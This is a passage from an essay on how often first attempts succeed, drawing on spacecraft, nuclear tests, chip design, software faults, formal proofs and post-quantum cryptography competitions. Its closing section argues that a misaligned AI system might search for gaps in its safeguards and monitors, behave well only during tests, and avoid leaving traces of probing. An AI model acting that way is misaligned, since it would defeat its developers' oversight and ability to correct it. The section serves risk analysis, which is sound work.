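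The board put part of the blame on Mars Observer's design, which its builders had adapted from a satellite meant for Earth orbit. Managers went on treating the spacecraft as a slightly modified version of a proven product long after they had changed much of it. They also did not retest many of the unchanged parts for a three-year mission between planets. Inheriting a design helped the Delta rocket because Delta did much the same job as Thor, but Mars Observer's inherited parts had to do a different job from the one they were designed for.

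Distance also hampered the rescue. In September controllers tried to turn on a small separate beacon on board, and radio astronomers in the United States and Britain listened for its signal. The board learned only while writing its report that the attempt could not have worked, because controllers had earlier commanded the spacecraft to enter a safe mode in which the beacon could not switch on.

The loss was not critical even for the scientists whose instruments were aboard. NASA put copies of most of them on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. One instrument was not reflown until Mars Climate Orbiter, which flew into the planet's atmosphere in 1999 because of a navigation error, according to the congressional *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*. One team's software had supplied figures in imperial units,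 and another team had read them as metric.

### What came before Apollo and Webb

The lunar module, which carried Apollo's astronauts between lunar orbit and the Moon's surface, landed successfully on all six attempts. *Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* (Erickson, 2020) describes the work behind that record. Up to 7,500 people worked on the module at one time, and the programme cost about $2.3 billion. The plans included ten versions for testing only on the ground.

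Joseph Gavin, the programme's director, worried more about leaving the Moon than landing on it. Explosive bolts had to fire, a blade had to cut the wires between the module's two halves, and the upper half's engine had to start, all at nearly the same moment. Engineers could test each action on Earth, but not the whole sequence under lunar conditions.

NASA therefore approached those conditions in stages. In January 1968, Apollo 5 flew a lunar module around the Earth without a crew. The module's landing engine shut down seconds after starting because the computer's limits were too strict, but controllers improvised and still fired the upper engine while the two halves were joined. Astronauts flew a module in Earth orbit on Apollo 9, and on Apollo 10 they took one to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface, where it spun wildly for a few seconds because a switch was in the wrong position.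 When Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the last 15 kilometres of the descent and the launch from the surface were almost the only parts that nobody had practised in space.

Each rehearsal exposed a mistake while it was still possible to return to Earth. But rehearsals can be dangerous too. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when an Apollo capsule caught fire during a practice countdown. NASA still works in stages. *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) describes a flight planned for 2027 in which astronauts will practise docking with new lunar landers in Earth orbit.

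The James Webb telescope had no such rehearsals. NASA built only one, and it had to unfold itself on the way to its orbit. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, meaning places where one fault could end the mission. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, Webb would have had a 71% chance of success. With a 1 in 100 risk at each point, that would have fallen to 3%. A 90% chance of success would have required an average risk of about 1 in 3,300 at each point.

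Nothing went seriously wrong when Webb unfolded in January 2022. We can't infer from one success how low the risks were, because even a telescope with a 71% chance of working would usually have worked. But the ground tests clearly removed some faults. Engineers folded and unfolded the sunshield repeatedly, and cooled the telescope and its instruments in a vacuum chamber for about three months. In 2017 the sunshield tore during a practice unfolding, and in 2018 a shaking test loosened some of its fasteners. Either fault might have ended the mission if it had first appeared in space.

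Webb's builders could stop and fix such faults because NASA kept postponing the launch. The telescope launched about 14 years after its original target date and cost around $10 billion. Students who find a fault in a CubeSat a week before launch have to fly it anyway or give up their place on the rocket.

### First nuclear tests, and Castle Bravo

Nobody can stop or fix a nuclear explosion once it begins, either. Success here means only that a device exploded roughly as its designers intended.

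Eight countries have announced a first nuclear test: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960), China (1964), India (1974), Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006). All eight devices exploded, and only North Korea's clearly fell short of its expected yield. It yielded less than a kiloton, although North Korea had told China to expect about four. Outside experts also doubt the yields that India and Pakistan announced.

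Seven successes in eight is far better than the record of new rockets or landers, but the eight attempts were not independent. Soviet scientists copied the American bomb with the help of spies, and British scientists had worked on the original. All the later countries at least knew that a bomb was possible. Newcomers with far more help could still fail. The new American weapons laboratory at Livermore could draw on eight years of national experience, but its first device, tested in 1953, exploded so weakly that part of the supporting tower survived.

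Trinity, the first nuclear test, is the most impressive because nobody had a working bomb to copy. The scientists had run many trials of the conventional explosives that had to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. Two days before the test, they fired a full-size dummy with no plutonium in it. The measurements suggested that the real bomb would fail, but the physicist Hans Bethe showed that the instruments could not have distinguished a good result from a bad one. The scientists went ahead because they trusted the earlier trials and their theory.

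Before the Trinity test, some physicists also wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a disaster from which no one could have recovered. No small experiment could safely test this, so physicists had to rely on theory. They correctly calculated that an explosion could not ignite the atmosphere.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lighter one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the heavier one, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, which made more tritium and increased the yield.

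The Castle Bravo bomb test was a harmful failure, even though the explosion was more powerful than the bomb's builders had intended. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died months later. Wind made the fallout worse, but the main error was in the physics.

The United States had successfully tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, but that device used liquid hydrogen fuel, so the test could not reveal a mistake about lithium. The designers could have found the mistake only by studying how lithium-7 behaves when very fast neutrons hit it, and they had little reason to study a reaction they thought unimportant.

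### Which precautions made the difference

Studying only the successes can be misleading, because the failed attempts had much of the same preparation. Mars Observer failed despite expert builders, years of preparation and plenty of ground tests. To show that a precaution works, we need to compare attempts that had it with similar ones that did not.

The best available comparison supports running the complete system before launch. CubeSat builders generally have to pass a vibration test, because a satellite that breaks apart could damage the rocket or its main cargo, but they don't have to show that the satellite will work. Mechanical failures were rare, while faults that a full working test might have caught were common. This evidence is only suggestive, because building a small metal box that survives vibration may simply be easier than wiring it correctly. Swartwout's view that poor testing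 also explains the silent satellites is an expert's guess, based partly on private conversations with project leaders.

The case for testing parts under realistic conditions rests mostly on individual cases, such as Mars Observer's valves and Webb's sunshield. These cases are persuasive because we can trace how a test, or the lack of one, led to the result. But we rarely hear about realistic tests that found no problems, or about untested parts that worked.

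Well-tested theory probably explains much of the nuclear record, but theory alone is not enough. Engineers understand gravity and rocket engines very well, yet most first landers failed. Castle Bravo's designers understood fusion well enough to build a hydrogen bomb but not to predict its yield.

Safety margins have the least evidence behind them, because none of these counts include how much margin the builders left. It still seems obvious that a stronger valve or a wider evacuation zone would have helped in particular cases. But a margin protects only against errors of about the size its designers had in mind. Allowing for a yield 50% above the forecast would not have been enough for Castle Bravo.

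The counts support experience most clearly, but experienced builders usually also have more money and time. A NASA technologist told SpaceNews that the agency's low-cost missions suffered "a lot of failures" at first and then improved. NASA could learn this way because it could afford each loss. Someone who has only one attempt has to get experience from rehearsals or from other people's failures.

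John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people underestimate how often a first attempt can succeed. Wentworth has run a workshop in which participants must decide where to place a cup so that a ball rolling off a ramp lands in it on the first try. They may test parts of the setup but may not do a full run beforehand. Most miss, but a few succeed, and Wentworth credits their methods rather than luck. In Wentworth's view, getting something technical right the first time is a rare skill, and people who lack it wrongly conclude that nobody can do it.

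Critics reply that someone who practised the entire run in a laboratory and then moved the ramp to another room would still have at least a one in ten chance of missing. Wentworth agrees, but thinks a careful person would recheck the parts in the new room. Another objection is that one full rehearsal of something as complicated as an atomic bomb proves little, and that builders would need hundreds to be confident.

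Wentworth is right that a low average success rate does not mean everyone has the same low chance, and the gap between flagship and inexperienced universities supports this. The workshop is weaker evidence, because if enough people guess where a ball will land, some will be right by luck, and their methods will look good afterwards. It would be more convincing if the people who succeeded could do it again with a different ramp.

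## Software and computer chips: faults that remain after testing

A mistake can sit in a computer program for years before anything goes wrong. Engineers call the mistake a *fault*, and they call it a *failure* when the system does the wrong thing. A fault leads to a failure if something triggers it, such as an unusual input. The Shuttle software fault that flew on two dozen missions never caused a failure, because the rare emergency that would have triggered it never happened.

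Faults that remain after testing complicate any count of first attempts. Whether a lander has survived its descent is usually clear within minutes, but a program may run correctly a million times and fail on the next run. The share of new programs that "work first time" therefore depends on how long people watch them. Success is easier to judge for computer chips, because their makers have to decide whether a design is good enough to produce.

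### First-silicon success

Engineers spend roughly half of a chip project checking the design, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. They do most of this in simulation, before a factory makes the first chip. Fixing a mistake after that is expensive because the factory needs new masks, the patterned plates that print the circuit. A design achieves *first-silicon success* if its first manufactured version can go into production without a redesign. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* calls such designs "functionally correct and manufacturable".

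Siemens, which sells software for checking chip designs, surveys engineers every two years with the Wilson Research Group. The older figures below come from *Part 12*, a Siemens post about the 2022 survey, and the newer ones from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Source of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical over the previous 20 years | About 30% | Industry lists |
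| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | Survey recruitment firm |
| 2026 | 5% | Survey recruitment firm |

The survey changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, so the fall from 24% to 14% may partly reflect who answered. Earlier respondents came from lists that included members of Verification Academy, Siemens' training site. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against comparing exact values from before and after the change.

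The fall from 14% to 5% is harder to dismiss, since both surveys recruited people in the same way. The 2026 survey included 320 people who work on this kind of chip. If the true rate were still 14%, a sample of that size would almost never produce a figure as low as 5%. But a larger share of respondents than before worked on processors and AI accelerators, and these harder projects could explain part of the fall. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presents the study, doesn't think the data support any single explanation.

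Siemens also has a commercial interest in chipmakers worrying about their testing, which is a reason to treat all the figures with caution. But this explains the decline less well, because the same interest existed in 2016, when the rate was 33% by Siemens's figures.

The size of a design alone does not explain the failures either. In 2016, smaller designs were less likely to work first time. In 2022, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates (the basic units of a digital circuit) needed a redesign because of problems with analogue circuits.

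Logic errors have long been the leading cause of chip redesigns, but some faults appear only when the parts work together. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail even when each block of the chip has passed its checks, because hardware, software and power supply interact in untested ways. The student teams who assumed that working parts would make a working CubeSat made a similar mistake.

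A redesign is costly but rarely puts the company out of business. An executive at the design-software firm Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four redesigns. As with new rockets, the 5% figure probably understates what engineers could do if they had only one try.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, which makes them much cheaper to correct than fixed chips. In 2024, 87% of FPGA projects let significant faults reach production, according to Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), while 86% of fixed-chip projects missed first-silicon success. The similar rates are weak evidence that the higher cost of mistakes doesn't by itself make engineers much better at avoiding them. The evidence is weak because the FPGA figure counts faults found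 after production began, while the fixed-chip figure counts redesigns before production.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software has no list of first attempts comparable to the list of rocket launches. Some of the best evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program separately. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile.

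Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million new random inputs. They compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests, and recorded a failure if any of 241 results differed.

Six of the 27 programs never failed on any of the million inputs. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. Whether this is a good record depends on what counts as the first attempt. If it is a single input, the average program had a 99.93% chance of success. If it is all million inputs, which Knight and Leveson equate with about 20 years of service, only 22% of the programs succeeded.

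The number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in total. The program with the most faults, seven, failed on 883 inputs, while one with three faults failed on 9,656. Another program had a single fault, which caused two failures in a million runs.

Such faults got past the 200 acceptance tests because they rarely caused failures. Even the worst program had about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a program that fails twice in a million runs would almost certainly pass. The 21 students who estimated their program's reliability gave a median estimate of 95%, and most of the programs did better than the students expected. The Shuttle's managers, by contrast, overestimated its reliability.

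### Why separate programs fail together

Knight and Leveson mainly wanted to test *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system accepts the majority answer. This should work very well if the programs fail independently, because two of them would rarely be wrong at once. If the 27 programs had failed independently, about 127 of the million inputs should have made two or more of them fail. In fact 1,255 inputs did, and two of those each made eight programs fail.

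The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how much voting would have helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two would have failed together on about 37 in a million. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, but a designer who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected a factor of more than 600.

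About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Students at both universities made these mistakes, so they did not come from one teacher or classroom. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at JPL, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

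The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described their work inaccurately. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in working environment would do little to prevent shared faults.

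According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method has attracted new interest because AI makes extra versions of a program cheap. If students with different teachers make the same mistakes, several copies of one AI model may well do so too, but we can't infer how often from an experiment on students.

Even the six programs that never failed may have contained faults. A million random tests without a failure justify 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about three in a million. This is good enough for most software, but not for software that many lives depend on. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand machines more than 300 years.

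In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Combining several less reliable programs doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to assume that the programs fail independently, and no practical experiment could confirm that assumption at the low failure rates required.

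### How many faults code contains

Engineers often measure code quality in faults per thousand lines. Knight and Leveson's programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, so the 45 faults that survived the acceptance tests amount to between 1.7 and 5.1 per thousand lines.

At that density, a million-line program would contain thousands of faults. The true number could be much lower, because professional teams test more thoroughly than students. It could be higher, because large programs have many more connections between their parts, and Knight and Leveson note that many faults occur in those connections.

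Another weakness of fault densities for released software is that they include only the faults somebody has found, so a published density is better read as a minimum. In 2026 an AI model examined 123 free software libraries that automated tools had already tested with large numbers of random inputs. It found hundreds of faults that those tests had missed, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site.

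### Reused code and the loss of the first Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. It calculated a number called the horizontal bias. According to BTW Media, the software converted this number from 64 bits to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed.

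The programmers had known that such conversions could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three could never grow large enough to make a conversion fail. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight path data.

The calculation served no purpose by then. It helped to align the system before launch, and it continued briefly after liftoff so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature because its launch procedure was different, but its developers kept the code, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

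A failed conversion did not have to destroy the rocket. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, because the designers assumed that a broken component had caused it and that the backup unit would take over. But the two units ran identical software, whereas Knight and Leveson's students had written different programs. The backup received the same data and failed at almost the same moment. The designers had guarded against random breakdowns, which rarely affect two units at once, but not against a design fault present in both from the start.

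Several tests could have exposed the fault. One would have fed simulated signals for Ariane 5's flight path into a real unit on the ground, but engineers did not run it because the project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's specification. Simulations of a complete flight used software in place of the real units, partly because everyone regarded the units as proven by their use on Ariane 4. Mars Observer's managers had made much the same assumption about parts designed for Earth orbit.

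Unlike Mars Observer's investigators, Ariane's could examine the failed hardware. Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch site, and investigators found the cause of the error in data from the units' memories. Engineers on the programme had assumed that software was correct until it proved faulty. The board recommended that they instead assume it was faulty until the best available methods showed that it was correct.

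### What a mathematical proof guarantees

The most demanding such method is *formal verification*. Engineers write a precise *specification* of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the program does it. Unlike a test, which shows only that the program worked on the inputs tried, a proof can cover every possible input, including the two in a million that a tester would almost certainly miss.

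A small program called a proof checker tests each step of a proof, and people can verify the checker separately. Such checking matters now that AI writes many proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that an AI system can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

The guarantee holds only if what the proof assumes to be correct is correct, including the specification, the checking tools, the operating system and the hardware. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how often such assumptions fail. It found 16 bugs in three verified research systems, each of which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers.

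| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to its surroundings | 11 | A duplicated message could overwrite newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A check had a condition that was always true |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. In one case, code generated from a verified program ran out of memory and crashed, because the proof did not cover memory use.

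One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, a property many users would expect. The program did have this property, but when Fonseca and colleagues removed it by changing seven lines, the changed program still passed the tool's check. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the property part of what they had promised, so both groups understood the program correctly but disagreed about its purpose.

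None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Protocols are notoriously hard to program, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are good evidence that proof removed the faults it covered, and that most of the remaining faults were in a few hundred lines of code and specification at the edges of the proof.

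### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for all but a few projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster method. Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 free software libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

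All the libraries belonged to a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on random inputs. Claude turned those tests into statements about every input and then proved them, in some cases after fixing a bug. The proofs are about the compiled code that a processor runs, so a faulty compiler could not invalidate them.

The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover 239 test programs, so they give no assurance about parts of a library that none of those programs use. They apply only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors instead. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a similar proof for one complete x86 program, so the restriction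 to RISC-V may not last long.

A more important limit is that Claude proved only that a program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, and not that its answer is right. A library for reading photographs could turn every picture upside down and the proofs would still hold. Such faults are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely cause the crashes and other obvious failures that automated tools detect.

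Proving that a program does the right thing requires a much fuller specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes AI-written proofs that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several important security properties. One is that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read that user's earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and define what "secure" means.

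That is much better than trusting everything, but 26,000 lines are enough to contain mistakes. At the fault density of the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote, they would contain about 40 to 130. The real number is probably lower, because a mistake in a specification often makes a proof impossible, so people notice it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part of verification is deciding what to prove and what to assume.

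Whether a proof could have saved the first Ariane 5 depends on what engineers chose to prove. The supplier of the inertial reference system followed its specification, which required the processor to stop after an error. Engineers could therefore have proved that the software met its specification, and the rocket would still have exploded. An attempt to prove that the software would never stop, whatever the input, would have failed at the unprotected conversion.

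The engineers could then have protected the conversion, or completed the proof by assuming that the horizontal bias would stay as small as on Ariane 4. That assumption would have been wrong for Ariane 5, but it would have appeared in the proof, where the new rocket's designers could have compared it with their flight path. In the actual project, according to the board, the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

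## Security systems, which must work against an opponent

One of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on two inputs in a million. An attacker who knew those two inputs could make it fail every time.

A program that rarely fails on random inputs may therefore still fail against an intelligent opponent. The average program failed on about 0.07% of random inputs, but at least 21 of the 27 programs (78%) would have failed against someone who had found their faults and could choose the input. Fixing most of a program's faults makes it more reliable in ordinary use but may not help against an attacker, who needs to find only one.

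An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. Finding that program's fault by random guessing would take about half a million tries. A computer can make that many quickly, but a burglar whom the police catch after one failed attempt doesn't get another. Codebreakers are in a stronger position than the burglar because they can study a published design in private for as long as they like.

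### NIST's public competition

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a computer, but replacing encryption takes years. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its final call for designs that would resist attack by a quantum computer. Some entries were for encrypting data and others for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

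In 2017, NIST posted 69 complete designs for post-quantum cryptography and invited anyone to attack them. It narrowed the field in January 2019 and again in later rounds, then released the first three finished standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024).

Each entry was required to take at least as much computation to break as finding a key for AES-128, a widely used cipher, by searching through its 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the designs that publicly known attacks had shown by November 2023 to miss this requirement. The last column below includes only those for which Bernstein lists a demonstrated attack, not just an estimate of the computation an attack would take.

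| Group | Designs | Broken | Broken by a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round designs | 69 | 33 (48%) | 20 (29%) |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) | 6 (13%) |
| Kept by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) | 4 (14%) |

The last two columns differ because a "broken" design may still be impossible to break in practice. EMBLEM missed the target by a factor of roughly 100, but breaking it would still take an impossible amount of work. The known attack on another design, LEDAcrypt, worked on only about one key in 230 trillion, so no ordinary test would have found such a key. Bernstein still counts LEDAcrypt as broken because the work the attack required, divided by its chance of success, fell well below the target. The rarity of these keys did give users some protection, since an attacker could not choose users' keys.

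Bernstein's other rules could make the measured failure rate too low or too high. He counts doubtful cases as safe, along with designs whose weaknesses nobody has published, so the true rate could be much higher. But he counts only the smallest version of each design, and some larger versions may have survived. Bernstein is hardly neutral, since he co-designed several entries and has often criticised NIST, but the paper names the attack behind each break, so others can check the count.

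About 30% of the designs were broken in roughly the first year. This may be normal for such competitions, because Bernstein had earlier estimated, from 15 entries to the contest that produced AES, that the chance of a public break within a year was about a third.

More surprisingly, the designs NIST kept broke more often than the ones it dropped. NIST kept 28 of the 48 designs that survived the first round, and ten of those later broke. Of the 20 it dropped, two broke. Bernstein calculates that choosing at random would give a result this bad less than 1% of the time, but warns that the calculation treats the breaks as independent. In fact, some were related, since four of the ten designs had similar mathematics and broke together, and two more were related designs that their teams had merged.

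One explanation is that NIST preferred fast designs and that fast designs are less secure. Another is that codebreakers concentrated on the designs NIST kept, so weaknesses in the designs it rejected remain undiscovered. Bernstein thinks both could be true. If the second is true, the measured failure rate depends partly on how hard people looked for weaknesses, which is not a problem when counting exploded rockets.

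### The late breaks of Rainbow and SIKE

Two designs lasted more than four years before researchers broke them. Rainbow, a signature design, was a finalist in NIST's selection. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could recover a Rainbow secret key in an average of 53 hours.

A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption design that NIST had advanced to the fourth round only weeks before. Their attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break the version meant to match the security of AES-128. Other researchers later broke a larger version in 11 seconds.

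Larger keys protect a design if attackers are only somewhat more efficient than its designers expected. They did not protect SIKE, because the new attack made the underlying problem easy. As with Castle Bravo, the designers' error was far larger than any normal safety margin.

A second pair of researchers independently found a fast attack on SIKE. Since two teams found and published attacks at about the same time, a government's codebreakers might have found one earlier and kept it secret.

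NIST held the competition because people feared quantum computers, but none of the 33 breaks came from a quantum attack. Bernstein suggests that NIST's rules may have given researchers more reason to look for non-quantum attacks. The absence of quantum breaks is therefore weak evidence that the surviving designs resist quantum attacks.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient but might also give attackers something to exploit.

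Quantum attacks already existed for some lattices with a simpler structure than those in ML-KEM. In *Understanding lattice risks*, a June 2026 post on his cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein asked how long that difference would keep ML-KEM safe, since earlier supposed barriers had failed.

Five months later Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased versions of Claude, that crosses that line in theory. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

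The panel concluded that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. At the sizes people use, it would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

As the components of a structured lattice get larger, the difficulty of a quantum attack rises much more slowly than experts had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA increase security by adding more components of a fixed size, so this result does not directly weaken them. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

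NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. The panel agreed that the move to them should continue, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) says that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. But Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure, and NIST had already chosen a backup, HQC, that uses different mathematics.

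These results do not amount to a broken standard, but they still matter because lattice systems have mostly weakened gradually. Bernstein's blog cites a 2010 paper that estimated that breaking one size of lattice would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many later papers each reduced that security a little, until designers moved to much larger lattices. A table that records only "broken" or "unbroken" does not show this kind of decline.

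### Opponents improve

The physics of flight stays the same however long a rocket has flown safely, but attackers may use better mathematics to break a cipher that has survived for twenty years, and AI now helps to produce that mathematics.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature design in a later NIST contest. The attack halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, according to CyberScoop. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, and its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, the newsletter qtonicquantum reports. The designers had known about the attack since June and had weeks to check it.

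Long use does not guarantee safety either. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses "have always existed" (Anthropic, 2026). They are unrelated to the lattice results. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Neither the companies nor the government has said which systems are affected or how badly (Johnson, 2026), so outsiders cannot yet include the weaknesses in a count of failures.

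A stronger opponent does not always win, though. In a 2023 discussion on NIST's forum about what AI might do to encryption, *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Westerbaan (2023) admitted that cryptographers had misjudged the effort needed for some attacks. But some problems may have no fast solution for any future AI to find. Claims of success can also be wrong. Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* describes a possible quantum attack on a lattice-related problem that alarmed cryptographers for about a week in the summer of 2026 before it appeared to fail.

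### What the failure counts measure

The competition was a form of iterative correction before deployment, so the 48% does not mean that half of all new encryption fails in use. The designers published their work so that other people would attack it, and NIST waited years before recommending anything. Picnic's designers, for example, replaced a broken version with one that avoided the attack, and NIST kept the new version. The 48% is closer to the share of rocket engines that fail on a test stand than to the share of rockets that fail on their first flight.

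The 25% figure is more useful for judging how much assurance a year of public review provides. It suggests that a design that survives that long still has a substantial chance of failing later.

An encryption standard's first attempt, in the usual sense, comes when the finished standard enters general use. NIST's competition had produced only three finished standards by August 2024. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but three cases are too few to establish a low failure rate. Official approval has failed before. Researchers broke the signature design SFLASH in 2007, four years after a European project recommended it. Bernstein (2024) can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition, but found surprisingly little systematic research on which ways of choosing work best.

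The counts also leave out programming mistakes. The reference software for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency security patches, although the design has not been broken. A proof that the software matches the design would rule out many such mistakes but could not show that the underlying mathematical problem is hard.

Engineers can correct some failures after deployment. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to replace a system's algorithms while it keeps running. The panel also encourages combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Bernstein compares keeping an older layer of encryption to wearing a seat belt.

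But replacing an algorithm does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If someone can later decrypt them, nobody can make them secret again. A break in encryption can therefore be an unrecoverable failure for the people who relied on it, even if everyone else switches to a secure system.

### Whether AI belongs in this class

Developers surround AI systems with safeguards, such as limits on what a system can access and monitors that look for misbehaviour. If an AI system could plan and had aims its developers did not want, it would have a reason to look for gaps in those safeguards. Its developers would then have to worry about the worst gap, and could learn little from a good average test score. The system might also deliberately behave well during tests, which a faulty rocket cannot do. The HAWK case strengthens this argument, because an AI model helped find a weakness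 that expert reviewers had missed.

One argument against applying encryption's failure rates directly to AI is that designers of encryption can expect to be attacked, while AI developers have some control over whether they face an attacker, because they train the system. The encryption rates assume a determined attack, so an analyst would have to multiply them by the chance that the AI attacks at all. If, to use invented numbers, that chance were one in ten and the safeguards then failed a quarter of the time, the risk from this source would be 2.5%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether training works.

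An AI system may also get fewer tries than a codebreaker. Probing a safeguard can leave traces, and developers who notice them can retrain the system or shut it down. Developers lose this advantage if the system can work out a weakness without testing it, or if nobody can reverse its first success.

In other respects, encryption is an easier problem than safeguarding AI. Cryptographers can define exactly what counts as a break, and they can design a cipher so that breaking it would take an enormous amount of work, such as 2¹²⁸ steps. AI developers have no equally precise definition of failure for their safeguards, and no comparable safety margin. Against an equally capable opponent, those safeguards could well fail more often than ciphers do.

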